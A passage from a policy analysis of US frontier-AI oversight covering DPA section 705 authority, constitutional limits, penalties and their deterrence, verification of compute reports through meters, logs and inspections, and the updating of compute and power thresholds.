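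A team of that size could plausibly test every model above 10^26 FLOP, though probably not every model above 10^25. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits the spending. Fees that rise with the number of models would be more dependable.

### Whether auditors would be independent

Most of the proposals let developers choose and pay their assessors. Both Anthropic's draft and the original FRONTIER Act's rules on annual audits forbid payments that depend on the results. This prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but an assessor could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Because there are only a handful of large developers, losing one client might take away a large part of an assessor's income.

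The original FRONTIER Act would also require licensed assessors to show that they were independent of the AI industry and to disclose their sources of funding. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, but could keep it if it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer then ignored. This gives assessors a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many, since an unnecessary warning does them little harm.

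The bill weakens that pressure by protecting licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people or their families could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Firms may need some protection before any of them will do the job, because a single claim could bankrupt a small firm. But a careless assessor would face only the loss of its licence.

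The simplest improvement would be for the agency to assign assessors and pay them from a fund that all covered developers contribute to. A developer could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest but could not choose a lenient one. Assessors would also change companies every few years, though the new ones would need time to learn how each company worked.

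## Legal authority and penalties

A federal agency can demand a report or send in an assessor only if Congress has authorized it to. Under the laws in force in December 2026, the US government can collect information about clusters and training runs, and probably inspect sites, but it has no general power to require tests or to stop a company from training a model. States and the European Union have gone further, though the state laws' maximum fines are small compared with the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

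### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government make private industry supply what the armed forces needed. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure (Mehra, 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*).

Section 705 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President gather information by demanding reports, requiring companies to keep records, and inspecting their "premises or property" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Since 2003, the section has expressly covered studies of how well American industry can support national defence.

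Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. With a 50 MW threshold, if the Department of Energy already held reliable figures for a site's power, BIS would have to get them from the department instead of asking the operator again.

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to use the Act but did not name a section. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concluded that the order relied mainly on section 705, based on its wording and the department's later statements. BIS had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. The order instead called for reports "on an ongoing basis".

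### Whether the order stretched the Act

Mehra argues that the order exceeded the president's authority under the Defense Production Act. Section 705 only covers information that helps to administer the Act, and presidents had used the Act to secure things in short supply, such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply. The order also included concerns about discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, which have little to do with defence. Mehra suspects that the reports were really meant to help the government write future regulations.

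The last point has some support. BIS said it wanted to know whether advanced models were available to the defence industry and what security risks they posed, but Mayer Brown also expected the reports to inform further licensing controls.

The rest of the argument is weaker. The 2003 wording allows studies of industrial capability whether or not there is a shortage. The remarks about discrimination and jobs come from the order's general policy statements, while its reporting duties applied to models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or evading human control. The Institute for Law & AI considered the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but was troubled by such aggressive use of section 705 in peacetime. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected even to peacetime surveys.

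Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read a vague law as granting a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to a plan for changing how the country generates electricity. At $200 an hour, the hours BIS estimated for its reporting rule would have cost all the companies together about $1 million a year. Even at ten times that cost, the rule would be hard to call a major question. A licensing system for training runs would be much more vulnerable to the objection.

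Mehra accepts that a narrower order could be lawful if it addressed specific threats and was clearly connected to defence needs. By that standard, a duty on operators of 50 MW sites may be easier to defend than one on developers. Tens of thousands of AI chips are industrial capacity in a fairly ordinary sense, and counting them resembles the surveys BIS has run for decades.

### The revocation and the Act's expiry

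President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of his predecessor's orders. Some accounts credit the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. In that order, he directed officials to review agency actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

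The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 intact. A later president could issue a similar order without going to Congress, and would face the same objections, because no court had ruled on them. The Act itself is less secure, because Congress has recently extended it for only months at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress extended the Act from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law then extended it to 11 December, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows.

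A bill to renew the Act until 2031 passed a House committee 41 to 0 in April but had no Senate companion by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 provides that its powers continue for two years after the Act lapses, but it is not among the few sections that Congress exempted from the expiry date. A company could therefore argue that the power to demand reports ended when the Act lapsed. Even if the government won, a duty meant to last for decades should not depend on a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

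### What existing law allows

| Power | Under existing federal law | What a new statute would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Section 705 allows it while the Act lasts | A permanent duty with its own thresholds |
| Inspect sites | Section 705 covers premises, but an operator can insist on a court order | Regular inspections and a warrant procedure |
| Require tests | No clear power; officials can ask for results that already exist | A duty to test, with standards and deadlines |
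| Block training | No ordinary power | Grounds for an order and a right to a hearing |
| Block release | Export controls can restrict foreign access | Power over release within the United States |

Section 705 lets the government obtain information, but it does not clearly let the government make a company produce new information through months of experiments. This limit probably explains why BIS proposed in 2024 to collect the results of safety tests without requiring companies to run any.

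Title I of the Act is more forceful because it lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials and facilities. In theory, officials could reserve AI chips for developers that met safety conditions, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Lawfare wrote that he probably meant Title I and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's requests for information. A court would probably be sceptical of an attempt to use Title I to stop a training run, because its purpose is to make companies produce things.

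Export controls come closest to a power to block a model's release. They can cover software as well as hardware, and showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. According to CSIS, the government used them on 12 June 2026 to cut off non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such an order can disrupt a commercial release, because few companies check their customers' citizenship. But it would not stop a developer from using the model internally or selling it to verified Americans. The controls also generally do not apply to software that anyone can freely download.

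Companies can also agree to restrictions voluntarily, and section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects them from antitrust claims over such agreements if the President approves them. These could include agreements to share test results or limit the growth of training runs. Unlike section 705, section 708 does not expire with the rest of the Act.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. A company could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework or an assessment of catastrophic risk forces it to express an opinion.

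The usual reply cites *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertisements. A report of a site's megawatts or the number of operations in a training run is factual enough. It is less clear that a safety framework resembles an advertisement, or that a company's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is uncontroversial.

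Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court covering California make this objection serious. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The businesses would have given those assessments to the state on request, without publishing them, so keeping a report confidential does not remove the problem.

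Both laws concerned opinions about what people say online, whereas a test of whether a model can help build a weapon measures what a product does. The government's interest in preventing mass casualties is also unusually strong. A drafter can reduce the risk further by asking for facts wherever possible: the tests a developer ran, the scores, the limits it had set and what it did when the model exceeded them. Officials can then judge the danger themselves.

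Orders to block a release raise harder constitutional questions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers a model's weights, which nobody can read as text. If it does, the government would need a strong justification to ban their publication. The developer would also have a due process claim to notice and a hearing, which must come before the order unless the danger is urgent.

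### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches applies to businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. They could get one without suspecting a crime, by showing that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan, such as a schedule covering every factory of a certain type. A register of sites above 50 MW would make such a plan easy to write.

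Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, although cities had regulated them for centuries. The government could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list, but data centres have a much weaker claim than hotels did.

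The hotel case also bears on the customer records that cloud operators might have to keep. Los Angeles had let the police inspect guest registers on demand and made it a crime to refuse. The Court struck down the law because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. A law that let officials demand a cloud operator's customer list on the spot would have the same defect. A subpoena would avoid this problem because the operator could challenge it in court first.

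Requiring a warrant should not burden the government much. Most operators will probably consent to inspection, and if surprise matters, a judge can issue the warrant without telling the operator. A delay of a day or two is unimportant during a three-month training run, but the largest sites could finish a run in about two days, so the statute should let inspectors apply for a warrant in advance.

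### Rules in force and their penalties

Of the four frontier AI laws in the table, only California's and the European Union's were in force on 5 December 2026. None of the four has a power threshold.

| Law or proposal | Status | Compute threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 10^25 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
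| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Due to expire 11 December 2026; no AI reporting rule in force | None | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | $1 million per violation per day |
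| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025 | 10^26 | At least $1 million a day (no maximum stated) |

The penalties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a report when it releases the model, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. A federal rule meant to find unfamiliar developers would need penalties that apply to companies of every size.

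The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company for giving false information or refusing access. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, counts each day of a violation separately. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that this may be more lenient than the state laws, which do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. That may be true for a company that breaks several rules at once, but the daily fine could be far harsher for a single missing report. After 94 days it would reach $94 million, while California might treat the whole period as one violation and seek $1 million.

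### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 the administration issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so companies have to comply with these laws unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down.

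The Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Its sponsors presented this as moving the safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, where they thought the government could run them better. State attorneys general would still have helped enforce the rules.

Critics thought the bill would take too much power from the states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

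There are good reasons to have a single federal system for notices of training runs and large clusters. If several states each ran their own filing system, a foreign intelligence service would have more places to steal the same information, and no state can do much with a warning about a weapons-capable model. The case for a federal system is weaker for laws on incident reporting and published safety frameworks, which already work at state level.

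Separating development from use would also be hard, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. A state law on how companies offer chatbots would probably survive, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not. Power thresholds would raise the same difficulty. A state could still make every 50 MW site report its electricity use, but if it also required the site to report how much training took place there, an operator could argue that this second reporting requirement regulated model development.

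By December 2026 Congress had moved away from preempting state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three newest federal bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress returns to preemption, it should override a state duty only once an equivalent federal duty has taken effect. The June draft gave large developers a year to hire their first outside assessor, so an immediate override could have left them without state or federal audits in the meantime.

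### Whether the fines would deter

At $2 per chip-hour, the 31,000 H100s at a 50 MW site cost about $1.5 million a day, or $140 million for a run of 10^26 operations. The table compares the penalties with these costs. The last row assumes a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of the run's cost | Equivalent running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act fine | $10,000 | 0.007% | 10 minutes |
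| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.7% | 16 hours |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 2% | 2 days |
| $1 million a day for 94 days | $94 million | 67% | 63 days |
| EU, 3% of revenue | $300 million | 214% | 202 days |

A company deciding whether to break the rule would compare the fine, multiplied by its chance of getting caught, with what it would gain. BIS estimates that reporting takes 333 hours a year, so a company would save about $67,000 by not filing. A $1 million fine would outweigh that saving if the chance of detection were above 7%, or above 67% if the reports took ten times as long. A company that badly wanted to keep a training run secret might still accept the fine.

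The same fine would do little to make a company delay a release for testing. At the 100 MW cluster in the testing timeline, six weeks of idle chips would cost $126 million. If the chance of detection were 50%, a fine would have to exceed $252 million to outweigh that cost. The EU's 3% fine would exceed that amount only for companies with more than $8.4 billion in revenue.

Daily fines also have a weakness, because if they stop when training stops, developers that train faster owe less. For a run of the same size, a developer that uses GB200s at a 50 MW site would owe $49 million instead of $94 million, and one that finishes in two days at the largest site would owe $2 million. The fines should therefore continue until the company files its report. A minimum fine based on the run's rental cost would also help with developers that have little revenue. At half the rental cost, the minimum would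 be $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations.

Penalties other than fines may matter more to a large company. A person who willfully ignores a demand under section 705 can be imprisoned for up to a year, which an executive may fear more than the $10,000 fine. The Act also lets a court order compliance before a violation has happened, and disobeying such an order is contempt. A new statute could go further and let a judge suspend an unreported run until the developer files its notice. At a 50 MW site, each day of suspension would cost the developer about $1.5 million in idle chips.

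## Checking reports and finding undeclared clusters

A regulator that receives a report from a 50 MW site has to find out whether the report is true and whether any other large sites failed to report. Arms-control inspectors call the first task correctness and the second completeness, and Parshall applies both terms to AI chips. An inspector can walk into a declared site, whose address is known, but has to search for an undeclared one among millions of buildings.

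*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit of an AI company in the same way. The auditor first confirms that the company used its visible computing as it claims, then that it has no other computing. An agency that did only the first would check only the computing that companies chose to show it.

### Counting the chips

The simplest check on a declared site is to compare the operator's list of chips with what is in the racks. An inspector can do this with a random sample of servers. The 31,000 H100s at a 50 MW site fill about 3,900 eight-chip servers. If 5% of the servers didn't match the list, a random check of 60 would find at least one mismatch about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60).

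An accurate inventory proves how much computing the site could do, but not how the operator used it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 methods by readiness, considers physical inspection usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't show what happens between visits. A national registry that followed each chip from the factory to its data centre would let inspectors compare serial numbers with sales records. The registry still needs engineering work but no new research.

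### Reading the electricity meter

A site's electricity use sets an upper limit on how much computing it can have done. Good billing meters are accurate to within 0.5%, and the figures come from the utility, which has no stake in what the chips were doing. But a monthly total doesn't show whether the electricity was used for AI training, climate simulation, or other heavy computing.

A faster power meter might distinguish training from inference. In conventional training, all the chips calculate together and then exchange updates about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a sonar technique that follows a faint rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, the technique detected at least 96% of training runs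 from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm in 1% of the periods without a large run.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Commercial smart meters usually record every 15 minutes or every hour, so an agency would have to install its own. An honest inference site would also set off about three false alarms a day, out of 288 five-minute periods.

Combining a whole day's readings works better. Kimpson and colleagues simulated operators who tried to disguise their training. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1% per day-long run, the method still detected at least 87% of runs under the most effective disguise the researchers found. In small training experiments, that disguise raised the compute needed by 93% to 267%.

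These numbers are encouraging, but they come from simulated data in which one job used 90% of the computing power. They may not hold at a cloud site with many customers. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real hardware, but only a single chip. A sensor around the power cable recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software that had learned only what permitted work (idling and inference) looks like flagged at least 99.9% of training periods. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 100 chips would raise about 270 a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. The software can also miss training without any sign of trouble if its reference recording is corrupt, which is a good reason for an inspector to supervise the recording.

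### Logs and the Dean–Larsen audit

Only a company's own records can connect chip-hours to a particular model. Cloud operators' billing records can already be used. Software can also classify computing jobs by how they use chips and networks, and in one set of tests it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested this method against operators trying to evade detection.

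One operator's logs can't show what a customer does with other providers. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the technical means exist to detect a developer that splits up its work to avoid regulation. Detection is much harder if cloud companies don't share information, which is one reason to have operators report their large customers.

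Dean and Larsen propose an audit that covers more than billing data. For each research job, the company would log the code and datasets as well as the chip-hours. If an AI agent started the job, the company would record which one, so that an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its origin. For inference, the company would log the model used, and also the text unless the customer's contract forbids storing it.

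An independent auditor would then check the company's published breakdown of its compute. The publication would include the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. Dean and Larsen want it to appear where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law.

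Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on AI research would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure assumes an independent auditor and safeguards beyond ordinary logging. It applies to a proposed scheme and doesn't come from real audits, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

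Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the size of the site. If the error is a share of all the computing, then at a 50 MW site with H100s it is about 4.2 million chip-hours over 94 days, or 6 × 10^24 operations, far below the compute threshold. At Colossus 2, which is projected to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 6% is 84,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 operations in 35 days. An auditor of the largest sites would need a considerably smaller error, or would have to look specifically for large runs.

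An early-warning rule is easier to audit than a slowdown because the auditor only has to determine how many operations a project used, not whether the project improves capabilities. A company also gains less by hiding a run that it is allowed to carry out.

### Hardware that records its own use

A chip that kept a trustworthy count of its operations would settle most disputes about training compute. H100s already have operation counters, but their designers meant them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common in data centres. If chip companies began in January 2027, that would happen between mid-2032 and 2035.

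Under another proposal, called proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model as it trains, together with a record of the data it used. An inspector reruns a few stretches of the training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. Rerunning a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about three days. That is feasible, but researchers haven't yet worked out a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

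| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and inspection | How much computing the site could do | What the chips did between visits | Now |
| Billing-meter records | The most computing the site can have done | Which kind of work it was | Now |
| Fast power meter | Whether a large synchronised run is likely | The run's size and purpose | Tested in simulation |
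| Billing and job logs | Who used the chips, when and for what | Whether the records are complete and honest | Now, if the operator cooperates |
| Secure counters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | Which model they produced, unless linked to logs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | That a declared process produced the model | Whether the developer trained other models | Needs research |

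The methods that work today suit a national regulator, which can demand records and punish lies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things governments can verify now or soon.

Treaties between rival states need stronger proof because neither side trusts the other's chips or paperwork. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on the network cables, repeated calculations and physical monitoring. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that such tools aren't ready. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A domestic reporting rule can start before these tools are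 ready.

### A worked consistency check

Suppose an operator reports that a site with H100s and 50 MW of facility power did a single training run of 2 × 10^25 operations over 94 days. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 10^26 operations in that time, so the reported run accounts for about a fifth of what the power supply allows.

| Over 94 days | 50 MW allows | The reported run needs | Unexplained |
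|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| H100-hours | 70 million | 14 million | 56 million |
| Average facility power | 50 MW | 10 MW | 40 MW |
| Energy | 113,000 MWh | 22,500 MWh | 90,000 MWh |

Ordinary uncertainty can't explain a gap this wide. Utilisation between 30% and 50% would put the ceiling between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The reported run could have occupied the whole site only if utilisation was 8%, which is hard to believe of a competent developer. If the site had GB200s instead of H100s, the gap would be even wider.

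Most explanations for such a gap are innocent. Half the building may be empty, or the other chips may have answered users' questions or run experiments. If the company divided its compute as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, serving customers and checking for misuse would take about 17.5 million of the 70 million chip-hours, and 5 million would be idle. That would leave about 48 million for research and training, of which the reported run used 14 million. Even if all 48 million had gone into one model, the total would be about 6.8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold unless utilisation exceeded 59% or the chips ran in 8-bit.

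The gap could also mean that the developer left out part of the run, such as reinforcement learning, or did not report a second run. The unexplained chip-hours amount to 8 × 10^25 operations. If they were used to train the same model as the reported run, that model is at the threshold.

The inspector should next ask for four things:

1. **The energy the site used over the 94 days, from the utility and any generators on site.** A figure near 22,500 MWh would mean that the rest of the site was mostly switched off. A figure near 113,000 MWh would mean that another 40 MW was doing something. Idle servers also draw power, so a figure in between would settle little.
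2. **The chip list, with types and installation dates.** Chips that arrived in the last week of the period would explain a great deal.
3. **The operator's quarterly breakdown of chip-hours and its list of large customers.** At $2 an hour, 56 million chip-hours would bring in $112 million, so if customers rented them, the payments should appear in the operator's accounts.
4. **The developer's own count, divided by stage of training.** It should also name any other clusters that contributed.

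If the answers are consistent, the inspector can close the file without visiting the site. If the site used nearly all its power and nobody can account for the chip-hours, the inspector should inspect it, with a warrant if the operator objects.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

A 50 MW site is hard to overlook if it uses the public grid. The power lines leaving a local substation carry about 6 MW each, so a site this size would need eight of them or a connection to the high-voltage network. The agency should first ask utilities for a list of every customer above 50 MW and compare it with its own register.

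This list will include steelworks, refineries and cryptocurrency mines. Federal energy statisticians have identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The mines' demand is as steady as an AI site's, so someone has to check what hardware they contain.

Utility data is weaker for sites that generate their own power, but satellite images can fill part of the gap. *How to Catch a GPU* reports on software that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every one below. Cooling equipment is the main clue, because a site with 10,000 H100s can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs a cooling plant normally found at a much larger building. The paper bases its 10 MW limit on a single analysis and warns that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A 50 MW site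 with H100s falls within that range. Building permits may give the first hint of a site under construction.

Chip sales records are better for showing which companies to question than for proving that no hidden site exists. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. The paper predicts that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could fill more than 30 sites of 50 MW.

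Chips that reported their own location would make the records more useful. Nvidia plans location checks for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives no start date and puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Such checks could show that a chip had left the country, but not which building it was in.

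The people who build and run an undeclared site may be the best source of information about it. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so 31,000 chips would need more than five repairs a day. The technicians who make these repairs, and the electricians and builders who worked on the site before them, could report it if the law gives them a safe way to do so. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so reports from workers, like satellite images, are less likely to reveal them.

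### Parshall's study of the electricity grid

In a November 2026 study, Parshall asks how small a training site could be detected through the power grid. The smallest case is 16 H100s, the limit above which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require registration. With cooling, they draw about 26 kW, roughly as much as 20 American homes. A 50 MW site draws nearly two thousand times as much.

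The study relies mainly on a customer's average demand and load factor (average demand divided by peak demand), both of which utilities can calculate with existing equipment. Training runs day and night, so its load factor is close to 1, while a typical business that closes in the evening has about 0.5.

These two numbers narrow the search quickly. Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, about 943,000 use more than 25 kW on average. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had demand steady enough for a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If that sample were representative, about 3,700 buildings nationwide would look suspicious, but a national model of the building stock gives about eight. Inspectors could visit all of the suspicious buildings under either estimate. Parshall concludes that utilities could almost always spot a training site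 that has its own meter.

Utilities have done this kind of work before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kW, about as much as the 16 chips.

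Equipment that shares a meter with a larger business is harder to find, because the business's own demand obscures it. For these cases, Parshall proposes random inspections of possible sites, and calculates how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a network within two years. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 sites of 16 chips each, and about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hold 16 chips. If inspectors visit 2.3% of those 235,000 sites, the chance of missing all 131 is 0.977^131, or about 5%. That takes about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year.

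| Total operations in the run | 16-chip sites needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,100 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 |

When developers divide training runs among sites, larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites and inspectors have to find only one. Dividing a run also means the developer has to buy and maintain extra equipment, and more people have to know about the run. For a sense of scale, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 workplace inspections a year.

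The estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and that officials can trust the meters. They leave out sites that generate their own power. Under less favourable assumptions about where the chips might be, the number of visits rises to about 6,700 a year for a run of 10^26 operations and 40,000 for one of 10^25. Inspectors could plausibly enforce the higher threshold even against a network of very small sites. At 10^25, they might need to make more visits than the workplace safety agency does, even though the rule covers only a handful of companies.

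## Updating or replacing the thresholds

A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP becomes outdated in two ways. More companies, including some far behind the leaders, exceed it as budgets grow and computing gets cheaper. Better algorithms also let developers produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so some highly capable models fall below it. Raising the threshold solves the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. Drafters therefore have to decide what the threshold is for before choosing how to update it.

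A single design change can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as conventional models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For a model of a given size, that would cut a run of 10^26 operations to less than 1.7 × 10^25. Griffin is one research result, and not every such saving holds at the largest scale, but a few that do would be enough for developers to train equally capable models below the threshold.

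Training compute could also become harder to define. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that future models may keep learning after release, and a law would then have to separate training from ordinary use. It also describes a hypothetical case in which a model above the threshold discovers a better design, which its developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. No counting rule now in force specifies whether the second model should be covered because of the first.

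### A three-year example

The table below projects both thresholds from December 2026 to December 2029. It rests on four assumptions:

- The largest training run in 2026 takes 10^27 operations, the rough figure that David Sacks gave for leading models. It then grows either fourfold a year, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time at about six months, or 2.8-fold, the rate that Sacks's figure implies since GPT-4.
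- Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, which is Vladimir Nesov's guess for the techniques of 2026.
- New chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. By Parshall's figures, the GB200 does 1.9 times as much as the H100, which Nvidia announced two years earlier.
- A 50 MW site has GB200s in 2026 and the newest chips in each later year. It trains for 94 days at 40% utilisation.

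| December | Largest run, fourfold growth | Largest run, 2.8-fold growth | Operations for an ability that took 10^26 in 2026 | Operations a 50 MW site can perform in 94 days | Power needed for 10^26 in 94 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 26 MW |
| 2027 | 4 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 19 MW |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 13 MW |
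| 2029 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 9.5 MW |

In 2026, a training run at the threshold is a tenth the size of the largest run. By 2029, it would be 1/640 the size of the largest run if the largest runs grow at the faster rate, and 1/220 at the slower rate. By then, a developer could also match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations using less than 1/25 of the computation. An unchanged threshold would therefore cover companies far behind the leaders and miss models as capable as some it covered in 2026.

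The slower rate is easier to believe. A run of 6.4 × 10^28 operations in 94 days would need about 6,100 MW even with 2029's chips, while one of 2.2 × 10^28 would need about 2,100 MW, close to the size planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site in 2028. Developers could train for longer or use 8-bit arithmetic, so the faster rate is still possible.

The chip efficiency rate is the weakest of the four assumptions because it is based on only two products. If efficiency grew 1.2-fold a year instead, the power needed for 10^26 operations would still fall to 15 MW by 2029.

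### Why the two thresholds may move in opposite directions

To find the power threshold that matches a compute threshold, divide the compute threshold by the operations that one megawatt can perform in a typical run. With GB200s, one megawatt performs about 3.8 × 10^24 operations in 94 days. By 2029 it would perform about 1.05 × 10^25. The matching power threshold then depends on what the government wants from the compute threshold:

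| Aim for 2029 | Compute threshold | Matching power threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present number | 1 × 10^26 | 9.5 MW |
| Double the present number | 2 × 10^26 | 19 MW |
| Cover runs above a tenth of the largest (2.8-fold growth) | 2.2 × 10^27 | 210 MW |
| Keep covering the abilities that took 10^26 in 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 0.35 MW |

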